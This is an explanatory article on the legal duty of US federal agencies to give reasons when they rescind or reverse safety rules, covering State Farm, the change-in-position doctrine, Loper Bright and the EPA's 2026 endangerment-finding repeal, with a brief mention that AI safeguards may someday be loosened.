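# Reasoned explanation duties when agencies rescind or reverse safety rules, and what they imply for loosening frontier AI safeguards

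## What US law asks of an agency that withdraws a rule

Federal agencies write much of the binding detail of American safety law, such as crash protection standards for cars and limits on soot from power plants. They can also withdraw these rules, which lawyers call rescission, revocation or repeal. A withdrawal is itself a legal act that the agency must explain in writing, and people harmed by it can ask a court to review the explanation. If the court finds the explanation inadequate, it can cancel the withdrawal, even if the agency was entitled to change its policy.

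An agency's duty to explain why it is withdrawing a rule rests on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 statute that governs how federal agencies make decisions and how courts review them. It also rests on four Supreme Court decisions between 1983 and 2020, which concerned airbags, swearing on television, overtime pay and immigration. In every field, anyone who drafts or judges a withdrawal needs to know what the agency must put in writing before it removes a safeguard. The same question now arises for artificial intelligence, although the APA binds only federal agencies, because governments and AI companies have adopted tests, access limits and other safeguards for the most capable models and may later loosen them.

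### Agencies and the power to make rules

Section 551 of the *Administrative Procedure Act*, as published by the National Archives, defines an agency as any authority of the US government, including one inside another agency. The main exclusions are Congress, the courts, and the governments of the territories and the District of Columbia.

An agency can make law only where Congress has given it that power by statute, and the grant usually comes with a purpose and a list of things to consider. For example, the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 directed the Secretary of Transportation to consider the available safety data and issue motor vehicle standards that were practicable, objective and responsive to the need for safety. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does this work on the Secretary's behalf. Justice White (1983), in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs.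 Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm*, explained that Congress did not write the standards itself because much of the technology was untested, and someone with expertise first had to study its effectiveness, its cost and the public's willingness to accept it. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* gives a similar account of delegation in general, and notes the common complaint that the officials who write rules answer to voters less directly than members of Congress do.

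A valid rule of this kind binds people and courts just as a statute does. Agencies issued 2,441 of these law-like regulations in 2025, according to *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* (Dobkin, Vesperoni and colleagues, 2026).

### Making a rule and unmaking it

Agencies ordinarily make rules through notice and comment under section 553 of the APA. The agency publishes a proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The proposal must identify the agency's legal authority and give either the proposed terms or a description of the issues. The agency then takes written comments from interested people, typically for at least 30 days. After considering them and making any changes it sees fit, it publishes a final rule with its answers to the significant comments and a "concise general statement" of the rule's basis and purpose. The final rule generally takes effect no sooner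 than 30 days after publication. Under a presidential order, a White House office reviews significant rules before publication, and the agency must prepare a cost-benefit analysis for those with large economic effects.

Bowers and Sheffner (2021) note in *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules* that in practice the "concise general statement" often grows into an extensive preamble, in which the agency answers comments and records the history of the proceeding. If the agency withdraws the rule years later, opponents will read that preamble first, because it contains the agency's own explanation of why it thought the rule necessary.

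An agency generally has to follow the same steps to withdraw a rule as to issue one, because the APA defines rule making as "formulating, amending, or repealing a rule". It must propose the withdrawal, take comments and publish a final rule that removes the old one. *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026) traces the Supreme Court's support for applying the same procedures to both to its 2009 *Fox* decision. The law slightly favors deregulation in one respect, since the usual 30-day wait before a rule takes effect does not apply to a rule that "relieves a restriction". A withdrawal can therefore take effect as soon as the agency publishes it.

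Agencies sometimes try to get rid of a rule faster by asking a court to strike it down. In 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked a federal appeals court to strike down the agency's own 2024 limits on soot, arguing that its previous leaders had exceeded their authority and unreasonably ignored costs. The court unanimously refused in June 2026 (Daly, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump EPA bid to abandon rule restricting deadly soot*), and the limits stayed in force for the time being.

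The APA also exempts military and foreign affairs, grants and contracts, and guidance documents from notice and comment. An agency may skip the procedure for "good cause" when it would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. In an April 2025 memorandum, President Trump told agency heads to use the good-cause exception to repeal regulations that are unlawful on their face. Under the White House's *Guidance Implementing the President's Memorandum Directing the Repeal of Unlawful Regulations* (2025), the agency should still publish an explanation of what is legally wrong with the regulation and address whether and why the exception covers the repeal.

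Courts have traditionally read the exceptions narrowly, and at least some still do. Hart-Curran and Kranz describe a 2026 ruling in which a federal district court in Washington canceled parts of a new rule on immigration appeals because the Justice Department had wrongly skipped public comment. The government had said the rule streamlined procedure, but the court found that it would deprive many people of their appeals. The government has appealed the ruling.

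### The arbitrary-and-capricious test

A court can set aside an agency's action even if the agency followed every procedural step. Section 706(2)(A) of the APA requires a reviewing court to "hold unlawful and set aside" agency action that it finds "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion". The act does not define those words. The standard account of them comes from Justice White's opinion in *State Farm*, which requires the agency to examine the relevant data and give a satisfactory explanation, with a rational connection between the facts it found and the choice it made.

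White went on to list four failures that will normally sink a rule. An invented case makes them easier to see. Suppose that an agency withdraws a safety standard for ladders, and that its statute directs it to weigh injuries against cost. The withdrawal would fail if the agency:

- relied on a factor that Congress did not intend it to consider, such as a wish to please a trading partner;
- ignored an important aspect of the problem, say falls from roofs, which were the reason for the standard in the first place;
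- gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence before it, for example that the standard does nothing, when its own figures show that injuries fell by half;
- offered a reason so implausible that neither expertise nor an honest difference of view could account for it.

Courts review the agency's explanation, so judges may not save the ladder standard just because they think it was an excellent idea. Justice White called the scope of review narrow and wrote that a court may not substitute its judgment for the agency's. Courts will uphold a poorly written decision if they can follow the agency's reasoning, but they will not fill gaps in that reasoning with reasons of their own. An agency may even withdraw a rule because it is seriously unsure whether the rule works, provided that the record supports the doubt and the agency explains it. Merely reciting "substantial uncertainty" is not enough.

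In *State Farm*, the car manufacturers argued that a withdrawal merely puts matters back where they would have been had the agency never acted, so courts should review it as lightly as they review a refusal to make a rule. The Court disagreed. White reasoned that a settled rule reflects the agency's informed judgment about how best to carry out its statute, and that an agency withdrawing the rule is reversing that judgment. It therefore owes an explanation for the change beyond what it might owe for not acting in the first place. He added that the same test applies whether an agency is adding or removing regulation, although he granted that removing a rule may be easier to justify because it may cost less than imposing one. Under this reasoning, an agency that withdraws a safeguard has to account for the change, even though one that never adopted it may have little to explain.

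Courts consider separately whether the statute permits the new policy. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges decide for themselves what a statute means, without deferring to the agency's reading. They still defer to the agency's judgment on facts and policy when they apply the arbitrary-and-capricious test. If an agency loses only because it explained a policy badly, it can often readopt the policy with better reasons, which it cannot do if Congress has forbidden the policy.

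### What winning and losing mean

A court that rules for an agency finds that its decision was lawful and adequately explained, without endorsing the policy or deciding whether it was the best available. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs EPA's Pollution Review Regulation Process* reports a typical case, in which environmental groups challenged an EPA rule on when changes to a major pollution source trigger a new review. The judges held that the rule was consistent with the Clean Air Act and was not arbitrary and capricious.

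When an agency loses, the court may cancel the decision (vacatur), send it back for a new decision or a better explanation (remand), or do both. If the court cancels a withdrawal, the old rule ordinarily stays in force. The same test applies to documents less formal than a rule. Law360's *DC Judge Undoes IRS Wind, Solar Tax Credit Limitations* reports that a federal judge vacated a tax agency notice that had made it harder for wind and solar projects to qualify for two credits, because the agency had not explained the change well enough and had given too little consideration to those who had relied on the earlier policy.

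The scope of such a ruling is disputed. Courts have long read "set aside" in section 706 as a power to vacate a rule for everyone. *Federal Administrative Law* (Hickman, Pierce and Walker, 2025) points out that the Supreme Court did not change this reading when it curbed nationwide injunctions in 2025. Law360's *Trump Admin Urges High Court To Curb APA Rule Vacatur* reports that the Trump administration has asked the Court to take up the issue.

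When a court rejects a withdrawal because the agency explained it inadequately, the agency can usually try again, and it may reach the same result after doing the analysis it skipped. Justice William Rehnquist, who dissented in part in *State Farm*, wrote that if NHTSA could provide a rational explanation, "it may adhere to its decision to rescind the entire Standard." But a second attempt takes time, and the old rule may bind the industry meanwhile. The agency may also find that the evidence does not support the withdrawal.

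### The four cases and their footing

The Supreme Court built the modern duty mainly in four decisions.

- In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), insurers defeated NHTSA's withdrawal of a rule that required airbags or automatic seatbelts in new cars.
- In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), the Federal Communications Commission won, because the Court found its explanation for a stricter policy on broadcast indecency good enough.
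- In *Encino Motorcars v. Navarro* (2016), a car dealership won against its own service advisors, who had sued it for overtime pay, because the Court refused to defer to a 2011 Department of Labor regulation that reversed a decades-old position with barely any explanation.
- In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the challengers won by five votes to four against the government's withdrawal of a program that deferred the deportation of people who had arrived in the country as children.

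Of the three cases, only *State Farm* concerned a safety rule. In *Fox* and *Encino* the agency was adding to the burdens on regulated parties, the firms that must follow a rule, and the Court still required an explanation. Lawyers call the principle drawn from these cases the change-in-position doctrine. It requires an agency that changes policy to show that it knows it is doing so, give good reasons for the new policy and consider the serious interests of those who relied on the old one.

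The duty is weakly grounded in the text of the APA, since the phrase "concise general statement" does not obviously call for the kind of analysis that courts now expect. Pierce (2026), in *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making*, notes that when Congress passed the act, the Supreme Court had most recently applied the arbitrary-and-capricious test in a 1935 case. The Court upheld the agency's action in that case because the agency's lawyer could suggest a plausible justification, and the agency itself did not have to find facts or give reasons. Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals court judge and now a justice, argued in 2008 that a related requirement, under which agencies must disclose the data behind a proposed rule, has no basis in the act's text. Pierce thinks the Court could make a good textual case for overruling *State Farm*. He hopes it will not, because he expects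 policy to swing from one extreme to the other with each new president if courts stop requiring reasons and evidence.

So far the Court has shown little sign of taking that step. It called the duty of reasoned decision-making important in *Loper Bright*, and it relied on the duty to explain a change in position in a unanimous 2025 decision involving the Food and Drug Administration. Even the narrower view that Rehnquist took in 1983 would still require agencies to give some explanation. He considered a change of administration "a perfectly reasonable basis" for an agency to reappraise the costs and benefits of its rules, and he would have accepted NHTSA's reasons on detachable seatbelts. But he and the three justices who joined him agreed with the majority about airbags, on which the agency had given no explanation.

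## Check whether the duty applies to the change

An agency can sometimes win in court without defending its reasons, by showing that it never owed the explanation its opponents want. It may not yet have taken any action that a court can review. It may have filled in the details of its old policy without reversing it. Or it may argue that it had to drop the old policy because the statute forbids that policy. Anyone who drafts or judges a withdrawal should check these points in that order before assessing the agency's reasons.

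### A final action

Under the APA, courts generally review only final agency action. Under the Supreme Court's usual test, from *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), an action is final if it both completes the agency's decision-making and either settles rights or obligations or has other legal consequences. A proposal to withdraw a rule fails this test because the agency may change its mind after reading the comments. A final rule withdrawing the old one passes, as does an order denying a company permission to sell a product.

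The duty is harder to apply to informal arrangements. In *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent* (2026), the challengers objected to an agreement under which the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) could give the addresses of undocumented taxpayers to the immigration enforcement agency, ICE. They argued that the IRS had changed its position on whether such sharing was legal without adequately explaining why. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many challenges to national rules, declined to block the agreement. One reason was that the challengers had not identified a final action, according to a Notice & Comment blog post by Reed Shaw of the advocacy group Governing for Impact, *The Change-in-Position Doctrine After Centro de Trabajadores (D.C. Cir.)*. An agency may therefore be able to change its practice in ways that seriously affect people without taking an action that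 a court can review.

Courts can still review an agency's withdrawal of a policy it adopted informally. In *Regents*, the Supreme Court reviewed the withdrawal of the program that shielded people from deportation, even though the government had created it by memorandum. The memorandum had set up a standardized process for deciding individual requests, which the Court considered close to adjudication.

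Challengers also need standing, meaning a concrete stake in the outcome. In the D.C. Circuit's *SSM Litigation Group v. EPA* (2025), a coalition of trade associations had standing because its members ran plants that the challenged rule regulated directly. The court noted that an association most needs to identify particular affected members when it represents people whom the rule does not regulate. Safety groups that oppose a withdrawal are usually in that position. Deadlines can also be short. For example, a company has 30 days to go to court after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) refuses to authorize its tobacco product.

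### A change from an earlier position

The fullest recent account of what counts as a change comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025), a case about flavored e-cigarettes. (The Court heard argument in December 2024 and ruled on April 2, 2025, and some commentary gives the earlier year.)

A 2009 statute bars companies from selling any tobacco product that was not on the market in February 2007, unless the FDA finds that selling it would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". In 2016 the FDA applied this requirement to e-cigarettes. That made most of them illegal to sell without authorization, but the agency delayed enforcement so that manufacturers could apply. By the final deadline in September 2020, more than 500 companies had applied to sell more than 6.5 million products. In 2021 the FDA rejected applications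 from two makers of flavored liquids because they had not shown, by a sufficiently robust method, that their sweet flavors had benefits over tobacco-flavored products. The companies complained that the agency had told them to expect an easier standard. The full Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas and neighboring states, agreed that the FDA had changed its requirements without warning.

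The Supreme Court unanimously set that ruling aside. Justice Alito divided the change-in-position doctrine into two steps. A court first asks whether the agency changed an existing policy. If it did, the agency must meet the doctrine's demands, though it need not prove that its new reasons are better than its old ones. If it did not, the court skips the second step but can still ask whether the agency's decision was rational.

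A formal rescission easily satisfies the first step. Alito's examples of a change include withdrawing a regulation in *State Farm*, widening enforcement in *Fox* and abandoning a decades-old practice in *Encino*. The step matters more when the earlier position appeared only in guidance, speeches or enforcement plans, as it did with e-cigarettes.

The companies had a reasonable complaint about scientific evidence. In slides from a 2018 public meeting, the FDA promised that "no specific studies" would be necessary, and in 2019 guidance it listed alternatives to long-term studies. Then, in an internal memorandum in July 2021, officials wrote that an application had a "fatal flaw" if it included neither a randomized controlled trial nor a longitudinal cohort study, which follows the same people over time. In a second memorandum in August, officials accepted other kinds of study, but the FDA withdrew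 it eight days later, just before refusing the companies' applications.

The Court still found no change. The FDA had never committed itself to a minimum standard of evidence in its public guidance. It had also warned that literature reviews were a weaker form of support, and both companies relied on one. The FDA told the Court that the memoranda had played no part in its decisions. The Court accepted this because it presumes that agencies act properly unless a challenger makes a strong showing of bad faith.

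The FDA had also never explicitly asked for a comparison between sweet and tobacco flavors. But it had repeatedly recommended comparisons between products and expressed concern about the appeal of sweet flavors to the young. Alito saw the requirement as a predictable outgrowth of that guidance. He also noted that the companies' own applications contained many such comparisons, which suggested that they had understood what the FDA wanted.

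The last of these disputes concerned enforcement. In 2020 the FDA had announced that it would concentrate on flavored e-cigarettes that use cartridges, while the two companies made bottled liquid for refillable devices. The Court held that the announcement gave them no safe harbor, since the FDA had also listed as a priority any product whose marketing was likely to attract minors. In *Fox*, by contrast, the broadcasting regulator had first exempted passing, non-literal swearwords and then abolished the exemption. The Court added that even if the FDA had changed its position on devices, it had a good reason, because survey data showed young people moving from flavored cartridges to flavored disposables. It also found that a belief about how an agency is likely to use its enforcement discretion is not a serious reliance interest, unlike the decades of industry reliance in *Encino*.

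Under this approach, an agency that has made few definite statements is less likely to be found to have changed its position. Alito conceded that applicants may have come away expecting a less demanding standard of proof, and he described an agency "feeling its way toward a final stance". Justice Sotomayor joined the opinion but rejected that description, because she thought the FDA had reasonably left applicants some flexibility. On either view, the companies lost because they could not point to a firm commitment. Officials can make a safeguard harder to drop quietly by writing it in definite terms and spelling out the conditions and exceptions.

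They would also do well to put it in a binding rule, because the Court did not decide whether the change-in-position doctrine covers nonbinding guidance. The Court assumed that it did because both sides had, but noted that it had traditionally applied the doctrine to more formal positions.

The FDA did not contest before the Supreme Court that it had changed course on one point. It had called companies' marketing plans "critical" to their applications, then decided "for the sake of efficiency" not to evaluate them. It argued that the error was harmless because it had since rejected other companies' applications after reading plans that were materially the same. The Fifth Circuit had replied that an agency's error is harmless only when the law would have required the same decision anyway.

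The Supreme Court thought this too strict. A court need not send a decision back if the error clearly had no bearing on the procedure or the result, as may happen when one of many supporting findings is unsound. But the Court also doubted the FDA's version, under which challengers would have to prove that an error had a substantial bearing on the decision. It endorsed Judge Henry Friendly's view that a court should generally send a badly reasoned decision back even if there is a strong possibility that the agency will reach the same result. It left the Fifth Circuit to reconsider the case. So an agency that skips a step may avoid having its decision sent back, but it cannot count on this merely because it would probably have decided the same way.

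### When the agency says the law left it no choice

Agencies often justify withdrawing a rule by arguing that it was unlawful, as the government did in *Regents*. Since *Loper Bright*, an agency can gain more from this argument than before, but the argument can also fail more completely.

For forty years before *Loper Bright*, courts followed *Chevron* (1984) and accepted any reasonable agency reading of an ambiguous statute. Such a statute could have several permissible meanings, and an agency that switched from one to another was making a choice it had to explain. *Loper Bright* overruled *Chevron* on the premise that every statute has a single best meaning, fixed when Congress enacted it.

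In the D.C. Circuit's *Centro* decision, Judge Edwards concluded that the tax statute unambiguously allowed the IRS to share a taxpayer's address with another agency. He reasoned that once a court has settled what a statute means, it does not need to know why the agency changed its interpretation, so sending the case back for an explanation would be "a useless formality".

Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Environmental Defense Fund v. EPA* (2026) describes a second 2026 decision of the same court, which raised the possibility of going further. Courts normally judge an agency's action only on the grounds the agency gave at the time, a principle known as the *Chenery* doctrine. In 2020, while *Chevron* was still law, the EPA issued a rule on when changes to a plant trigger a new pollution review. Environmental groups argued that the agency had relied on its power to fill gaps in an ambiguous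 statute, so the court could not now uphold the rule as the statute's best reading. Judge Henderson doubted whether *Chenery* still applies to pure questions of statutory meaning, but she did not have to decide, because the EPA had argued in the rule that its reading was the best one. If later courts adopt her suggestion, an agency that gave a poor legal reason, or a different one, could still win as long as its policy matches what the statute requires. Americans for Prosperity Foundation cites a district judge who reached that conclusion in a consumer finance case, and another who noted the same tension without resolving it.

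An agency that rescinds a rule only on legal grounds has no other justification to offer if a court reads the law differently. Since the early 1990s, the EPA had let plants avoid liability for excess pollution if they could prove that an emergency had caused it and that they had taken all reasonable steps to limit it. In 2023 the agency rescinded this defense because it concluded that the Clean Air Act did not allow it. It argued mainly that the defense intruded on the courts' power to set penalties and, in the alternative, that the defense created gaps in emission limits that the act requires to be continuous.

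Both arguments failed in *SSM Litigation Group*. The D.C. Circuit had undermined the main one in a 2024 case decided after the EPA issued the rescission, and the agency conceded the point. Judge Rao rejected the alternative because excusing a violation of a limit is different from suspending the limit, and a plant that claims the defense admits that the limit still applied. The EPA might have had good policy reasons for ending the defense, such as cleaner air near the plants, but it had not given any. The D.C. Circuit therefore reversed the rescission without requiring anyone to show that the defense was good policy.

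How much of the duty to explain survives *Centro* depends on how much discretion the statute gives the agency. Arguing in Notice & Comment for a narrow reading of the decision, Shaw points out that Edwards repeatedly confined his remarks to statutory interpretation, and that many statutes expressly or implicitly give agencies discretion. If Congress tells an agency to set "reasonably necessary or appropriate" standards for workplace safety, the agency must still explain why it now thinks a weaker standard is appropriate. It must also explain how it will wind down the old policy, if the statute leaves that open, and address any earlier factual findings that the new policy contradicts.

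This reading seems right, and advocates of regulation are not alone in accepting its main limit. Michael Pepson of Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a group that generally favors less regulation, thinks the change-in-position doctrine has no role where a court simply settles what a statute means. But he too makes an exception for statutes that delegate interpretive discretion to the agency. Most safety statutes leave a great deal to the agency's judgment. The vehicle safety act behind *State Farm*, for example, requires standards to be practicable and to meet the need for safety, so an agency could rarely claim that the act forced it to withdraw one. When a statute merely permits a withdrawal, the agency must still decide whether to go ahead, and it owes reasons for that decision.

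### The endangerment finding

The EPA's 2026 withdrawal of its main finding on climate change is the largest current test of the no-choice argument. Section 202(a) of the Clean Air Act requires the EPA to set emission standards for new vehicles if it judges that their emissions contribute to air pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". In 2003 the EPA refused to regulate greenhouse gases under this section, saying that the act did not cover global climate change and that regulation would be unwise in any case. The Supreme Court rejected both reasons in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) and told the agency to address the scientific question. In 2009 the EPA found that six greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, and it began setting vehicle standards the next year. Industry groups and others challenged the finding in the D.C. Circuit on five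 grounds, all of which failed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *EPA to Revisit Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding*.

In August 2025 the EPA proposed to rescind the finding and every vehicle standard that depended on it. It argued that it lacked legal authority, and it also challenged the science. Citing a report that five outside scientists had written for the Department of Energy, it called many of the 2009 assumptions "unduly pessimistic". Climate scientists and the National Academy of Sciences strongly disputed this in their comments. In January 2026 a federal court declared that the Department of Energy had broken the law on advisory committees, which requires open meetings and balanced membership.

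The EPA dropped its attack on the science in its final rule, issued on February 12, 2026. The Administrator wrote that he still had concerns about the 2009 analysis, but the agency did not rely on them, according to the *Climate Brief* from Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program. The EPA wrote that its reading of the act meant "we cannot resolve remaining scientific controversies in this regulatory context" (quoted in Pillion, 2026).

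Kranz, Jenks and Dewey (2026), in *Eliminating the Foundation*, separate the agency's arguments as follows:

- Section 202(a) covers only pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure, and greenhouse gases do their harm globally.
- The EPA must ask whether emissions from new American vehicles endanger health on their own, and those emissions are too small a share of the total to matter.
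- It must weigh the cost and effectiveness of regulation before it makes any finding of danger, and regulating vehicles would be costly without measurably affecting the climate.
- Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress before it takes on an issue of this size, and Congress has not given it.
- Even if the EPA did have authority, regulation would be futile, and the futility is reason enough to repeal the standards.

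Switching from a scientific argument to a legal one had obvious attractions for the EPA. An agency that contradicts its own earlier factual findings must justify the change in more detail than usual, and the EPA would have had to do so against most of the scientific community, with a report that a court ruling had already tainted. The legal argument allowed it to leave the 2009 findings unanswered. If the courts agree that the Clean Air Act gives the EPA no authority, then under the reasoning in *Centro* they should not require further explanation. A legal victory would also last longer. A later administration could revisit a scientific judgment by collecting new evidence, but Harvard EELP notes that if the courts hold that the act does not cover greenhouse gases, no future administration could regulate them under it unless Congress changed the law.

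In return, the EPA gave up the deference that courts still show to an agency's judgment on facts and policy. The Supreme Court has also already considered much of what section 202(a) means. In 2007 it had "little trouble" concluding that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the act, and it said that American vehicle emissions contributed meaningfully to greenhouse gas concentrations. It added that agencies usually whittle away at large problems over time, which makes it harder to claim that a partial remedy is futile. The third argument also resembles one of the five grounds that failed in the D.C. Circuit, which was that the EPA should have weighed how effective the regulation following from its finding would be.

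The EPA replies that everyone has misread *Massachusetts*. It says the Court interpreted only the act's general definition of "air pollutant" and did not settle how far section 202(a) extends. It adds that later decisions, including *Loper Bright*, require a narrower reading of each section. American Energy Alliance's *Historic Victory* supports the EPA, arguing that elected representatives, not agency staff, should make policy decisions on this scale. Gary Bryant, a Virginia litigator, told Virginia Lawyers Weekly (2026) that critics accuse the EPA of ignoring climate science, but that the real legal dispute is about the agency's role under the act.

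For the opponents, Kranz and colleagues answer that the Court in 2007 was considering section 202(a) itself and rejected an early form of the major questions argument in the same case. They add that Congress has never removed the authority and has built on it in later legislation. Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Trump EPA's Endangerment Finding Repeal* objects that the EPA has merged the question of whether greenhouse gases are dangerous with the question of what to do about them, which it used to answer separately. It argues that insisting on answering both at once lets the EPA avoid saying whether the gases endanger anyone.

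Under current case law, the opponents have the stronger statutory argument. The D.C. Circuit must follow *Massachusetts* unless the Supreme Court overrules or narrows it. But the Supreme Court has changed a great deal since it decided that case 5–4, and it has cut back the EPA's climate powers over other sources of pollution.

If the legal argument fails, the rescission will be weak, because section 202(a) requires the agency to judge whether the emissions are dangerous, and the EPA has declined to make a new judgment. Under the 2007 decision, the agency can avoid regulating if it finds that greenhouse gases play no part in climate change, or if it reasonably explains why it cannot or will not decide the question. Unlike the agency in *SSM Litigation Group*, the EPA has a fallback in its futility argument. But in 2007 the Court also dismissed the agency's policy objections to regulating because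 they were unrelated to the judgment the statute requires.

The futility argument also means that the EPA has to defend facts again. To show that vehicle standards hardly affect the climate, the EPA had to model their effect, and it did new modeling after the comment period had closed. In April 2026, health and environmental groups and a group of 24 state attorneys general petitioned the agency to reconsider. They argued that the final rule was not a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal, which is the test for whether the public had a fair chance to comment. According to the petition that Physicians for Social Responsibility publicized, commenters would have found critical flaws in the modeling if the EPA had shown it to them. A court could therefore reject this fallback argument on procedural grounds alone.

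### Where the litigation stands

Health and environmental groups challenged the repeal on February 18, 2026, the day it appeared in the Federal Register, as did eighteen young people whose claims rely partly on the Constitution and religious freedom law. An electric vehicle trade association filed two days later, and a coalition of states, cities and counties led by Massachusetts filed in March. The D.C. Circuit is hearing the cases together. The repeal took effect on April 20. It eliminated the federal greenhouse gas standards for vehicles from model year 2012 onward (Jones, 2026, *GHG Emission Standards Face Clean Air Act Tests*).

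Since then the parties have argued mainly about timing. Most of the challengers asked the court to delay scheduling the main briefs while the EPA considered the petitions about its modeling, according to Climate Litigation Database's *American Public Health Association v. EPA*. On April 22 the court said it would not ask for a briefing plan until it had dealt with preliminary motions, according to the order quoted in Menton's *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* (2026). In May the young challengers asked for a stay, which would suspend the repeal during the case. In late July a large group of challengers asked the court to pause the proceedings for 30 days, again because of the new modeling. Six months after the first filing, the court still had not scheduled briefs on the merits, as Watts Up With That? complained in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026). That site supports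 the repeal and accuses the other side of stalling.

The car industry's position is mixed. Harvard EELP describes the rescission as largely unwanted by industry. But in June manufacturers urged the court not to reinstate the old standards (Guillén, 2026, *Automakers urge court not to reinstate Biden climate standards*). They warned they would have to take "drastic actions" to comply, including restricting sales of cars with combustion engines. The longer the case lasts, the more companies will have planned around the repeal.

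The government's arguments may also conflict in a separate Supreme Court case on whether federal law bars Colorado communities from seeking compensation for climate damage under state law. If the Clean Air Act does not cover greenhouse gases, it is harder to argue that the act displaces such claims, and Harvard EELP lists more nuisance suits against industry among the possible results of the rescission. *Conservatives rattled by Trump DOJ's Supreme Court climate brief* (Chemnick, 2026) reports that some of the president's allies thought in June that a Justice Department brief to the Court sent mixed signals about the EPA's position.

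The challenge to the rescission was still pending on November 19, 2026 (Jones, 2026, *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests*), and it appears to have entered December without a decision. Many lawyers expect the Supreme Court to make the final decision. Jeff Holmstead, a lawyer at Bracewell, has suggested that a win in the D.C. Circuit would be "in some ways" the worst outcome for the administration, because officials want the case to reach the Supreme Court (Bracewell, 2026). A win in the lower court might give the justices less reason to take the case, and *Massachusetts* would remain a precedent that the next administration could use.

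## Consider the narrower changes first: the airbag case

When an agency does owe an explanation, a court will often first ask whether the agency considered changing the rule before abolishing it. The duty to consider this comes from *State Farm*, in which NHTSA had found a fault in one part of its crash protection standard and withdrew the whole requirement. The standard's history matters to the result because NHTSA had introduced the fault itself some years earlier, almost by accident.

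### Standard 208 from 1967 to 1981

In 1967 the Department of Transportation issued Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 208, which required seatbelts in all new cars. Too few people wore them, so in 1969 the department proposed also requiring "passive restraints", devices that protect people in a crash without their having to do anything. It mainly had airbags in mind. Its first notice was titled "Inflatable Occupant Restraint Systems", according to the D.C. Circuit's *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Department of Transportation* (1982), the appeals court ruling the Supreme Court later reviewed. In 1971 the department decided to accept automatic seatbelts too, which move into place when the occupant closes the door. These belts needed an emergency release. To keep people from leaving them undone, the department proposed a release that would loosen the belt without separating it.

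The 1972 version of the standard required passive restraints in cars built after August 15, 1975. Until then, manufacturers could fit ordinary belts with an ignition interlock, which kept the car from starting until people buckled up. Most chose the interlock, and drivers hated it. In 1974 Congress barred NHTSA from requiring interlocks or accepting them as compliance. It also gave itself a veto over any future standard that manufacturers could meet with something other than seatbelts.

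A few months before the ban, NHTSA had agreed that an automatic belt could have an ordinary latch that people could unfasten, as long as an interlock and a buzzer prompted them to refasten it. When Congress outlawed those devices, NHTSA dropped the condition but still allowed the latch. A manufacturer could then comply by installing a belt that the owner might unbuckle once and never use again.

The requirement then changed with each new Secretary of Transportation. William Coleman suspended it in 1976 because he expected the public to resist the devices, although he thought them feasible and affordable. He proposed a trial with up to 500,000 cars. Brock Adams dropped the trial within months and issued a new version in 1977, which applied to large cars from model year 1982 and to all cars by model year 1984. Manufacturers could choose between airbags and automatic belts, and NHTSA assumed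 that 60% of new cars would have airbags and 40% automatic belts. It estimated that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths and more than 100,000 serious injuries a year. The D.C. Circuit upheld this version in 1979, and Congress did not use its veto.

Andrew Lewis, the Reagan administration's first Transportation Secretary, reopened the rulemaking in February 1981, citing the car industry's difficulties. In April NHTSA postponed the first deadline by a year and proposed rescinding the requirement. The White House announced both steps in a package of economic recovery measures. In October, after written comments and public hearings, NHTSA rescinded the requirement, ten months before the first cars had to comply. By then the industry had spent a substantial part of the $550 million it needed for production. White counted about 60 rulemaking notices over the life of the standard.

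### NHTSA's case for rescission

NHTSA still accepted that airbags worked, but manufacturers had changed their plans. They now intended to put automatic belts in about 99% of new cars, and most of these belts would have the detachable latch. NHTSA reasoned that such a belt, once detached, was no different from an ordinary belt, which only 11% of motorists wore. The requirement would cost about $1 billion a year, or $89 for the average car, including extra fuel. NHTSA said it could not find that cost reasonable for a benefit that might be minimal. It also feared that motorists would see the belts as expensive and ineffective regulation. Some might cut them out of their cars, and the public might turn against later efforts to promote seatbelts.

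State Farm and an association of insurers challenged the rescission and won in the D.C. Circuit. That court reviewed the decision more strictly than usual because Congress had looked at the safety standard several times and had not changed it. The Supreme Court rejected the stricter test. White wrote that Congress's later reactions, short of legislation, neither raise nor lower the standard of review. He also rejected the manufacturers' argument for a looser test for rescissions, because the vehicle safety act provides for court review of orders "establishing, amending, or revoking" a safety standard and draws no distinction between them.

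### Remove the option that fails

White accepted for the sake of argument that detachable belts would not work. He concluded that this finding alone would justify no more than an amendment barring manufacturers from using detachable belts to comply. It gave no reason to doubt that cars needed passive restraints or that airbags worked. NHTSA itself had written in its 1981 analysis that it had no basis for changing its earlier conclusion that airbag technology was sound. Yet its statement explaining the rescission did not contain a single sentence on requiring airbags alone.

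The idea was familiar to the department, which had started with airbags and added belts only because it believed them to be equally effective. NHTSA also had the figures for a comparison. In its regulatory analysis, it estimated the price of an airbag system at $200 to $330 per car if every new car had one. The D.C. Circuit found that NHTSA had studied some lesser changes with impressive care, such as making small cars comply before large ones or exempting the center front seat, but had made no effort to compare the costs and benefits of airbags.

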